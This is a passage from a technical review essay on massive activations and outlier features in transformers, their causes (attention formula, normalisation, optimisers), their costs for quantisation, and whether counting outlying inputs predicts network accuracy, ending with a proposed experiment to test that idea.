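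Researchers still disagree about the details of how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer, and that they then reduce the diversity of the representations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single channel of the amplifying block's input, whose value must pass a threshold. It argues that a rival explanation from the same year holds for only a few models.

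Before each block, a normalisation layer rescales the token's vector to a fixed length. Suppose a vector has 1,000 channels, two of them at 1,000 and the rest around 1. After rescaling to a length of √1,000, the two large channels are about 22 and the others about 0.02. The small channels hold most of what distinguishes this token from others, so the next block receives nearly the same vector for every token with these large activations. The running vector keeps the small channels at their original size.

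### Attention heads with nothing to add

A constant vector at the start of every text can be useful. Each head in an attention block gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1. A head that specialises in matching brackets must do this even when the text has no brackets. It can then place nearly all the weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. This adds little to the result because the vectors that heads draw from such tokens are comparatively small, as An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*.

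Kaul and colleagues removed the requirement that the weights add up to 1. If x_i is the score of token *i*, their weights are

weight of *i* = e^(x_i) / (1 + the sum over all available tokens *j* of e^(x_j))

If ten tokens all have a score of −5, the standard formula gives them 100% of the weight in total, or 10% each, while this one gives them 6% in total. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the change reduced the share of cases in which the first token got the most attention from 53% to 2%. The first token's kurtosis fell from 515 to 175, but the kurtosis of later tokens stayed about the same, at 144 compared with 142. Perplexity went from 22.9 to 22.7.

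An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2. Multiplying the attention output by a learned factor that depended on the context prevented the outliers, and so did giving each head an extra learned token to attend to. Adding a learned vector to the output didn't, whether or not the vector's strength depended on the context. The researchers conclude that the outliers normally let the network turn down a head's output when it isn't needed. With the learned factor, perplexity was 26.95 instead of 27.24. The loss fell faster early in training but ended at a comparable level.

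An and colleagues attribute the outliers to the attention formula, while Kaul and colleagues attribute them mainly to the optimiser. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an outlier. An and colleagues set their threshold at 1,000 times the average, which picks out massive activations. In the GPT-2 experiment by Kaul and colleagues, changing the attention formula also had its main effect on the first token.

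### Normalisation layers

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
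| The same, but inputs normalised only for attention scores | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A squashing function applied to each channel separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The largest activation shrank by a factor of 7 to 42, and perplexity improved slightly. Attention sinks remained common, so they don't depend on massive activations, although the two occur together in standard models. Sun and colleagues also tried gates that adjust the attention output according to the current representation. The gates nearly eliminated the massive activations with little effect on perplexity.

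The exact formula for normalisation matters less. He et al. compared several, and with each one the peak kurtosis during training was over 10,000 times its initial value. The highest peak came from a version with no trainable weights, so those weights cannot be the only cause.

They then designed a block without the standard normalisation layers. To keep training stable, it scales down what each block adds and limits the size of the attention scores. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, the kurtosis peaked at around 20 in the new design and above 1,000 in the worst layer of the standard one, and both had a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's average kurtosis exceeded 600, while the new model's peaked below 10. Both reached the same loss, but that comparison used only 6 billion training tokens.

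In the standard layer with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between the representations of different inputs rose above 0.8. The earlier example with one neuron at 100 suggests how outlier features could make representations similar. He et al. think similar representations also encourage outlier features, but they acknowledge that their argument isn't fully rigorous.

### Adam and other optimisers

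Most developers train transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, but Adam changes both by the same amount. If we rotated the axes so that the first one pointed along the gradient, Adam would move straight along it. Adam's path therefore depends on which directions correspond to single weights, which could explain why the large activations line up with single neurons.

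To test this, Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table shows results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. All used the modified attention weights and a normalisation layer with one trainable scale shared by all channels. The two models that used plain gradient descent were trained for eight times as many steps as the others.

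| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (adaptive, without momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The optimiser clearly matters, but it can't be the only cause. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but went back to standard attention weights, the kurtosis was 323. When they went back to a separate trainable scale for each channel, it was 381. Perplexity stayed between 26.7 and 27.3.

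They also conclude that attention sinks and outlier activations are unrelated. Their results for a small Llama 2 model cast doubt on this. The activation kurtosis for later tokens was 170 in the standard model, 181 with the new attention weights alone, 170 with OrthoAdam alone, and 7 with both. If the two phenomena had separate causes, OrthoAdam alone should have reduced the outlier activations.

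Another optimiser, SOAP, also rotates the gradient, but it adapts the rotation during training. He and colleagues compared it with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, in a standard model with 125 million parameters. (Dropout means randomly switching off some neurons during training.)

| Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6 | 16.00 |
| AdamW, no dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 |
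| AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| SOAP, no dropout, higher learning rate | 5.1 | 14.80 |

SOAP achieved a lower held-out error than AdamW, so the AdamW runs were suboptimal by the definition used here. Kurtosis was also much lower with SOAP, so this looks like a case where outlier features reveal poor training. But among the three AdamW runs, each change lowered the perplexity and raised the kurtosis, so anyone using outlier features as a sign of poor training would have picked the worst run as the best trained.

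When training a 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues made AdamW less adaptive by increasing the small constant it adds to the divisor. This reduced outlier features, bringing peak kurtosis below 10, but slowed learning considerably.

The size of a model's massive activations is also a poor guide to how well training went. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained had similar largest activations, 1,848 and 1,855, but perplexities of 9.5 and 10.7. The model with the lower perplexity had seen twice as many tokens as the standard model, and the other had an unsuitable Adam setting. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but raised perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.4. Of all the optimiser settings they tried, the lowest learning rate produced the highest perplexity, 11.8, and the smallest massive activations.

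Sun and colleagues suggest the sink ratio as a better indicator of healthy training, since extreme learning rates and the lack of weight decay reduced it. However, in their own data, keeping the learning rate constant instead of gradually lowering it raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 56.8% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

### Token frequency

Unusual token frequencies don't fully explain large activations, although they do cause odd token vectors. Common tokens such as full stops and newlines often produce massive activations, but at the start of a text nearly every token does, whether it is common or rare.

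The few exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their vectors are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. So under-trained tokens are the most likely to lack massive activations at the start of a text. These experiments only observed finished models, and none changed how often tokens occurred to measure the effect on the activations or the loss.

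### Reducing outliers after pretraining

*S²D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image networks with the same architecture. The largest activations increase in that order, as does the amount of pretraining. Chavan and colleagues attribute the increase to prolonged training with AdamW, but the networks also differ in their training data and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

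A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. In one layer of SigLIP2, the largest singular value and its direction supplied 93% of the combined size of all contributions to the largest activation. The corresponding figure for CLIP was 5%. Chavan and colleagues therefore added a penalty that shrinks the largest singular values while the network trains on a new task:

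penalty = (λ/3) × the sum of σ³ over the selected singular values σ

Ordinary weight decay penalises σ², so it pushes a singular value of 10 down ten times as hard as a singular value of 1. The new penalty pushes the larger value down a hundred times as hard as the smaller one.

After ten epochs of further training on ImageNet with the penalty, SigLIP2's largest activation was 60 in one layer and 615 in another, compared with 176 and 1,166 after further training without it. Accuracy was 85.0% in both cases. An activation of 615 is still very large, so the experiment shows only that the network can do without part of the excess.

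In a model that answers questions about pictures, the same method raised accuracy on one test from 47.6% to 55.4%. The penalty may therefore help in ways unrelated to outliers.

### High-norm patches and registers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that some patches end up with much longer vectors than the rest. In DINOv2, a self-supervised network, most vector lengths, or norms, were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm patches appeared around the 15th of 40 layers. They emerged only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Two networks trained with labels or captions had high-norm patches even at a smaller size, so size and training length don't fully explain them.

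High-norm patches tend to lie in plain backgrounds, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on the vectors of single patches to find out what the high-norm ones represent. The models identified a patch's position 42% of the time for normal patches and 23% for high-norm ones, and they reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately. But they were much better at identifying what the whole image showed when given a high-norm patch. From one randomly chosen patch, a model could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time if the patch was high-norm and 17% if it was normal.

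Darcet and colleagues infer that large, well-trained networks reuse uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. These high-norm patches can appear in ordinary images, so an image that contains them isn't necessarily an outlying input. They overwrite local detail, which can be a problem for tasks such as outlining objects.

The proposed remedy was to give the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. After training with registers, no patches had unusually long vectors. The registers had them instead and served the same role. Classifying aircraft from a single register was 71% accurate, compared with 73% from patches with long vectors in a network without registers.

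Registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% and its score for labelling regions of an image from 46.6 to 47.9. The improvement was much larger for a method that uses the network to find objects without labels, whose score on one collection rose from 35.3 to 55.4. But registers lowered the same method's score from 38.8 to 37.1 when it used OpenCLIP, a network trained on captions.

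*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to imitate registers in a trained network by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors. This could make retraining unnecessary.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which re-examines the original claims across architectures, describes high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms. Like the percentile cut-offs discussed earlier, a fixed percentage would classify some tokens as high-norm in any network. Darcet and colleagues chose a cut-off of 150 because the norms in DINOv2 formed two distinct groups, though they note that the right cut-off can vary between models.

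### Avoidable, but often in use

Chavan and colleagues regard outliers as products of the optimiser that serve no necessary function. An and colleagues see them as a working part of the attention mechanism, citing earlier studies in which removing outliers from trained models without compensating for them severely reduced performance.

These positions can be reconciled. A trained model may depend on large activations because its weights developed around them, while a model with another way to do the same job might never develop them. The attention experiments support this, since the outliers disappeared when heads had a direct way to reduce their output. The register results also support it, although registers move the long vectors rather than eliminate them.

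There is less evidence that outlier features at ordinary tokens have a function. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't represent anything meaningful, mainly because models trained without them had about the same perplexity. In their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the kurtosis of activations at later tokens fell from 352 to 3.0 and the perplexity from 13.4 to 13.3. They also point out that the same channels are large regardless of the text, but this is weaker evidence, because a constant can still be useful to a network, as the biases in its layers are.

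These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, trained on much less text than commercial models are. Large activations may matter more at a larger scale, or for abilities that perplexity doesn't measure well.

### The cost of low precision

Large activations cause problems mainly when someone quantises a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A simple 8-bit method divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 equal steps. If the largest activation is 4, each step is about 0.03. If it is 100, each step is 0.79, and an activation of 0.3 becomes zero. With a largest activation of 3,818, as in the standard model of Sun and colleagues, each step is 30, and every value between -15 and 15 becomes zero.

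Quantization can severely degrade models that work well at full precision. When He and colleagues converted both weights and activations to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4 in their standard AdamW model, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 in a model that combined their new block with SOAP. An and colleagues found that quantization raised perplexity from 27.24 to 93.44 in the standard GPT-2, but only from 26.95 to 29.22 in the one with the learned factor. For SigLIP2, the penalty on singular values left full-precision accuracy at 85.0% but raised 4-bit accuracy from 65.6% to 73.0%.

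Better quantisation methods can avoid much of this damage, such as by keeping the few large channels at higher precision, but they make the computation more complicated. Kaul and colleagues deliberately used basic methods. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits with one of these methods raised the model's perplexity from 10.2 to about two million. The original model is usable, so the failure shows that its numbers are hard to compress and is little evidence of how well it learned from its training text.

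Kurtosis doesn't perfectly predict how much quantization degrades a model either. When He and colleagues made AdamW less adaptive in training their small standard model, kurtosis fell from 61 to 44 and full-precision perplexity fell from 15.40 to 15.19. But at 8 bits, average perplexity rose from 59 to 216, with large variation between repetitions.

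## Does the number of outlying inputs predict accuracy?

Someone might count outlying inputs to choose between networks trained on the same data, to decide when to stop training, or to estimate a finished network's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. A count could be useful for only some of these purposes. Measures of how well representations cluster have had some success at ranking networks and picking a stopping point. In a study of radar images, the number of outlying inputs predicted accuracy on new data poorly.

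### Ranking networks trained on the same data

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict how well networks generalise. Each participant wrote a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned a number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. This gap is the error on new images minus the error on training images. The program had no access to the new images.

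Each of the eight tasks had its own collection of networks, which differed in settings such as depth, batch size and weight decay. The organisers trained every network until it classified nearly all its training images correctly or reached a fixed training loss. Even so, two networks with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy, depending on the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

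An ordinary correlation could have been misleading here. If deeper networks generalised better, a program that merely detected depth would have looked like a good predictor. The organisers therefore sorted the networks into groups that shared certain settings and compared pairs within each group. For each pair, let G record which network has the larger gap and M which one receives the larger number from the program. The score is

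score = the minimum, over the choices of shared settings, of I(G; M) / H(G)

where H(G) is the uncertainty about which gap is larger, and I(G; M) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once M is known. Both are averages over the groups. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100. A program that ordered 80% of the pairs correctly in every group would score about 28, and one that ordered 60% correctly would score about 3. (One that got every pair backwards would score 100, because its answers would be just as informative.)

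Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. Part of it was the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of the classes with the distances between them. With ordinary straight-line distances, the spread of class *i* and the index are

S_i = √(the mean of ‖φ(x) − μ_i‖² over the images of class *i*)

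DB = (1/C) × the sum over *i* of the largest value, over *j* ≠ *i*, of (S_i + S_j) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖

In the worked example with classes A and B, each class has a spread of √4.25, or 2.06. The index is 4.12/10 = 0.41 for the good network and 4.12/4 = 1.03 for the worse one, so it separates the two networks, as the variability measure did. Both are averages, so neither can show how many images are outlying.

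The table gives scores for the two tasks whose answers were public. "Blend errors" are the network's errors on images made by averaging two training images of the same class. Sharpness, an older measure, is the opposite of flatness.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin, first layer | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Davies-Bouldin, third layer from the end | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Blend errors | 0.0 | 22.8 |
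| Davies-Bouldin × blend errors | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Sharpness | 1.8 | 15.9 |

A score of 25 corresponds to ordering about 79% of the pairs correctly, which is respectable, but Natekar and Sharma chose that layer to suit these two tasks. They recommend the first layer for comparing unfamiliar architectures, and the index at that layer had very little predictive value for the CIFAR-10 networks. They also suspect that clusters in the penultimate layer may be tight regardless of the generalisation gap, as one would expect from neural collapse.

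The winning entry was the product of the index and the blend errors. On the four hidden tasks, it scored 44.0 for photographs of flowers, 12.6 for pets, 9.2 for Fashion-MNIST and 25.9 for a second collection of CIFAR-10 networks. It had scored zero on the first CIFAR-10 collection, so its success depended on the networks as well as the images. Natekar and Sharma don't give hidden-task scores for the index alone, so we can't tell how much clustering contributed to the win. Other entries also had uneven scores. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) reports that its best measure on the hidden tasks also did poorly on Fashion-MNIST.

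The contest gives some evidence that looser clusters go with worse generalisation, at least in well-chosen layers. Every network in it had fitted its training data, so the results don't cover networks whose training stopped too early. This is a serious gap, because stopping too early is the failure most likely to leave many inputs outside the clusters.

### Measures that need no labels

The Davies-Bouldin index requires a label for every image. Several other measures use only the representations, as a count of outlying inputs would. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested seven of them on 260 pretrained vision models and six image collections. None of the seven counts outlying inputs, but some respond to how scattered the representations are. For each model and collection, the researchers fitted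 a linear classifier to the frozen representations. They then compared the models' rankings by test accuracy and by each measure, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

The most reliable measure overall was the intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers one needs to describe a point's position among the others. If r₁(i) and r₂(i) are the distances from point *i* to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the estimate for *N* points is

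dimension = N / (the sum over *i* of ln(r₂(i)/r₁(i)))

This works because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The estimate is about 20 dimensions if the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, and about 2 if it is about 65% further away.

Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlation was −0.76 for photographs of flowers and −0.63 for ImageNet, but only −0.18 for scenes and −0.21 for satellite images. Among ResNets alone, the correlation was not statistically significant on four of the six collections.

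Another measure, RankMe, showed the opposite pattern. It estimates how many directions the representations make use of:

RankMe = e^(−the sum over *i* of p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the *i*-th singular value of the matrix of representations divided by the sum of all of them. Four equally strong directions give a value of 4, and a single direction gives 1. Across all models, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46. Within the RegNet family, it was between 0.70 and 0.94. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't use these measures to rank different architectures together.

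The training objective mattered as well. A measure called Self-Cluster is 0 when the representations are spread evenly over a sphere and 1 when they all coincide. Among 32 self-supervised models, less clustering went with higher accuracy on five of the six collections, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.91. Among models trained with labels, the measure was uninformative. In self-supervised models, then, scattered representations may be a good sign. (Self-Cluster ignores classes, so representations can be widely spread overall and still have class clusters.)

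The method of measuring accuracy can even create a correlation. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 0.33 when the researchers used their linear classifier, and at 0.04 when they classified each image by its nearest neighbour. They attribute most of the 0.33 correlation to the numerical method that fitted the classifier.

These results are only indirect evidence about training, because the 260 models had different architectures and training data.

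### Clusters differ between equally good networks

Architecture can change the clusters without changing accuracy much. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad categories and tested whether the images in each category formed groups that matched its original, finer classes. The groups matched less well in vision transformers than in ResNets of similar accuracy, so judging training by these clusters would wrongly make the transformers look worse trained.

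Repeated training runs of the same architecture produced similar clustering scores but grouped the images very differently. This suggests that two runs could leave the same number of images outside their clusters, but not the same images. The stragglers identified by Ciceri and colleagues were much more consistent, but those were images the network misclassified. The groups here lay within a category that training did not require the network to divide in any particular way.

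A class can also be scattered and still be easy to classify. In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) rank each input's neighbours from nearest to farthest and record the rank of the first one from another class. This rank is low for most members of a class that has split into several small groups, because a network may have placed other classes between the groups. They warn that their measure doesn't indicate accuracy, since a network can classify both split and compact classes well if they are clearly separated from the others.

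### Choosing a stopping point

Comparing stages of one training run avoids many of these problems because the architecture and data stay the same. The signal can still depend on which inputs are tracked. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 CIFAR-100 classes and tracked how the networks represented five kinds of flower that were not among those classes.

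The networks reached accuracies of 92–97% on the 15 familiar classes. To measure clustering, the researchers grouped the representations without using labels and compared the groups with the true classes, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The best layer of each network scored 0.71–0.84 for the familiar classes but 0.04–0.26 for the unfamiliar flower classes. As training continued and accuracy rose, the score for unfamiliar classes often levelled off, and in most networks it fell at least once. Stopping training when unfamiliar inputs were best separated could therefore mean stopping before accuracy on the familiar classes had peaked.

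The flowers' representations were poorly clustered but still useful for classification. In the network that scored 0.04, a linear classifier trained on labelled flowers identified 67% of new ones correctly, compared with 20% by chance.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found a case where longer training makes part of the representation worse. They studied how 16 self-supervised methods represent small patches rather than whole images. Patch representations are useful for segmentation, which means labelling every part of a picture. For all 16 methods, segmentation was better at some earlier point than at the end of training, although the training loss had converged and whole-image classification generally kept improving.

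When Dai and colleagues used a method called DINO to train a network on the same image collection that they used to test segmentation, the final network still scored 4.0 points below its best earlier version, so overfitting to a different collection doesn't explain the drop. The score measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap, from 0 to 100. The full training run was therefore longer than was best for segmentation, though it could still have been the right length for classification.

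To find a good stopping point without labels, the researchers divide the patches into clusters with *k*-means, a program that assigns each point to its nearest cluster centre. One might then count the patches that lie closer to another cluster's centre than to their own, but that count is always zero because of how *k*-means works. As with a calibrated cut-off, the procedure fixes the answer in advance. Dai and colleagues instead compute

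estimate = (distance to other clusters) − (spread within clusters) + λ × (number of directions in use)

The first term is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster, and the second is an estimate of the clusters' radius. The third is RankMe applied to patches from different images. The weight λ gives the two kinds of information equal influence across the saved versions of the network, so λ can't be calculated until the run ends.

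On average, the estimate put about 78% of the pairs of saved versions in the right order, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.57. The best alternative adapted to patches had a correlation of 0.33. Results varied a lot between methods. On one collection, the correlation was 0.90 for SwAV and 0.00 for DINO.

Choosing versions by this estimate raised the segmentation score by an average of 3.0 points over the final version, close to the 3.6 points gained by choosing with labels. Much of the gain comes from one method, MoCo v3, whose score on one collection rose from 5.9 to 42.0. The average gain across the other methods is about 2.0 points.

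In MoCo v3, the decline happened because the patches came to occupy too few directions, while in DINO it happened because the clusters became less separate relative to their spread. A count of outlying patches might rise in DINO but could fall in MoCo v3, since patches that collapse into a small part of the space end up close together. This is a guess, because Dai and colleagues did not count outlying patches.

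### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled images

Suppose someone wants to know how accurate a trained network will be on new images without labelling them. If many of the images are outlying, should they expect many errors?

Rainey and colleagues tested this with radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained 50 ResNet-20 networks, each from different initial weights, on simulated images with heavy random noise. For each network, they calibrated a neighbour-distance detector to flag 1% of a reference set of noisy simulated images.

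The four networks examined in detail flagged 1–2% of new noisy images as outlying. On simulated images without noise, one network flagged 66–75%, depending on the number of neighbours, and another flagged 87–94%. Yet these two networks classified 98% and 91% of the noise-free images correctly. The table gives the results for noise-free simulated images and measured (real) radar images, using only the nearest neighbour.

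| Network | Simulated: outlying | Accuracy, others / outlying | Measured: outlying | Accuracy, others / outlying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2% | 98.9% / 98.2% | 30.2% | 76.3% / 52.2% |
| B | 92.0% | 83.2% / 91.7% | 30.3% | 84.7% / 68.6% |
| C | 48.3% | 99.9% / 98.3% | 15.8% | 82.8% / 72.3% |
| D | 90.6% | 96.1% / 93.2% | 32.1% | 91.7% / 77.8% |

Among the measured images, every network's error rate was 10 to 24 percentage points higher on the outlying images than on the rest, so the detector picks out riskier images in that set. Among the simulated images, being outlying made little difference, and network B was more accurate on its outlying images than on the rest.

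The share of images flagged as outlying is a poor guide to accuracy, whether we compare image sets or networks. All four networks flagged far more of the simulated images than of the measured ones, yet classified the simulated images more accurately. Network D flagged the largest share of measured images and was also the most accurate on them.

A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong. If *q* is the share of outlying images,

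accuracy = (1 − q) × (accuracy on the others) + q × (accuracy on outlying images)

Without labels, we know only *q*, so we have to take the two accuracies from other data. On new noisy images, network A correctly classified 95.9% of the ordinary images and 82.7% of the outlying ones. With these figures, the formula predicts 87% accuracy on the noise-free simulated images and 92% on the measured ones. The actual accuracies were 98% and 69%.

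Across all 50 networks, those that flagged fewer measured images tended to be more accurate on them. The correlation between accuracy and the share not flagged was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was not statistically significant for any of the other three sets. For measured images taken from a steeper angle, it was 0.02, but there were only 114 of these images. For new noisy images, it was −0.13, but the cut-off held the flagged share near 1% in every network, leaving hardly any variation to correlate with accuracy.

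Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. The result covers only one detector and one kind of image, but it is a fairly clear example of a network handling outlying inputs well.

### Confidence and separation as alternatives

We can also estimate accuracy from the network's confidence. Suppose a network classifies 90% of labelled held-out images correctly. We find the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, then measure what share of new images exceed it. If 75% do, we estimate an accuracy of 75%. Unlike a distance detector, this method accounts for ambiguous images, but it fails if the network is confident about unfamiliar ones.

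One can also measure how cleanly the new representations separate into groups, as Dai and colleagues did with patches. Overlap between groups suggests that the network can't tell the classes apart. Even when the groups are well separated, the network can still misclassify an image by placing it in the wrong one.

Rainey and colleagues also measured the gap between the new data and the reference data as a whole, using the Henze-Penrose divergence. They report results similar to those for the neighbour distance, but left the details for a later publication. The similarity is unsurprising, since both methods measure whether the network represents the new images differently, and it represented the noise-free images differently even though they weren't hard. They did not test a confidence-based estimate, so we don't know whether one would have done better on the same networks.

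### How to test the hypothesis

To find out whether many outlying inputs reveal poor training, researchers would have to vary the training and keep everything else the same. A reasonable experiment would look like this:

1. Train one architecture on one data set with three durations, two optimisers, three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay. This gives 36 combinations. With five random seeds each, there are 180 networks.
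2. Choose the layer and the detector before seeing any results. Set each network's cut-off to flag 1% of its training images, leaving each image out of its own reference set.
3. Divide the held-out images into three parts. Use one to measure the validation loss, one to count outlying inputs and one to measure the final test error.
4. Fit a model that predicts the test error from the validation loss alone, and another that also uses the prevalence of outlying inputs. Compare their predictions for combinations of settings that played no part in the fitting.

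The cut-off in step 2 could detect overfitting, but not clusters that are equally loose for training and new images. The experiment therefore needs a second count with a fixed rule, such as flagging every image whose distance from the nearest class mean is more than half the distance from that mean to the next one. Researchers could count flagged training and new images separately.

The harder test is whether prevalence improves on the prediction from validation loss. Networks whose training stopped very early will probably have both many outlying inputs and a high test error, so a plain correlation would be easy to find. But anyone with labelled validation images could already see that those networks were bad. If prevalence predicts test error on its own but adds nothing to validation loss, the hypothesis is right that outlying inputs accompany high error, but counting them is useful only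 when labels are scarce. If prevalence doesn't predict test error even on its own, the hypothesis fails for that architecture and data set.

A small improvement from adding prevalence could also be an artefact of measurement noise. With 5,000 validation images and an accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the validation loss is noisy in the same way. If the networks differ by only a point or two, any second measurement related to accuracy may help by averaging out some of that noise. Repeating the analysis with validation sets of different sizes would show whether the improvement disappears as the noise shrinks.

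With only 50 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020), another entry in the contest, cites a study of over 10,000 networks, which found that evaluations of such measures can mislead when they cover few models.

None of the studies described here ran this whole experiment. Jiang and colleagues' contest varied the training and used a careful score, but it also varied the architecture. Natekar and Sharma measured average spread instead of counting outlying inputs. Rainey and colleagues fixed the architecture, the detector and the cut-off rule, but they reported the share of outlying inputs for only one training recipe, using 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds.

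They may already have had the networks for a rougher test. While choosing how much noise to add, they also trained networks without noise. These classified only 11–26% of a set of measured images correctly, compared with 73–92% for networks trained with the chosen noise level. Counting the outlying images in both groups would not isolate the effect of training, because adding noise also changes the data. But if the count couldn't distinguish networks that differ this much in accuracy, it would be unlikely to detect the smaller differences between networks trained at different learning rates.
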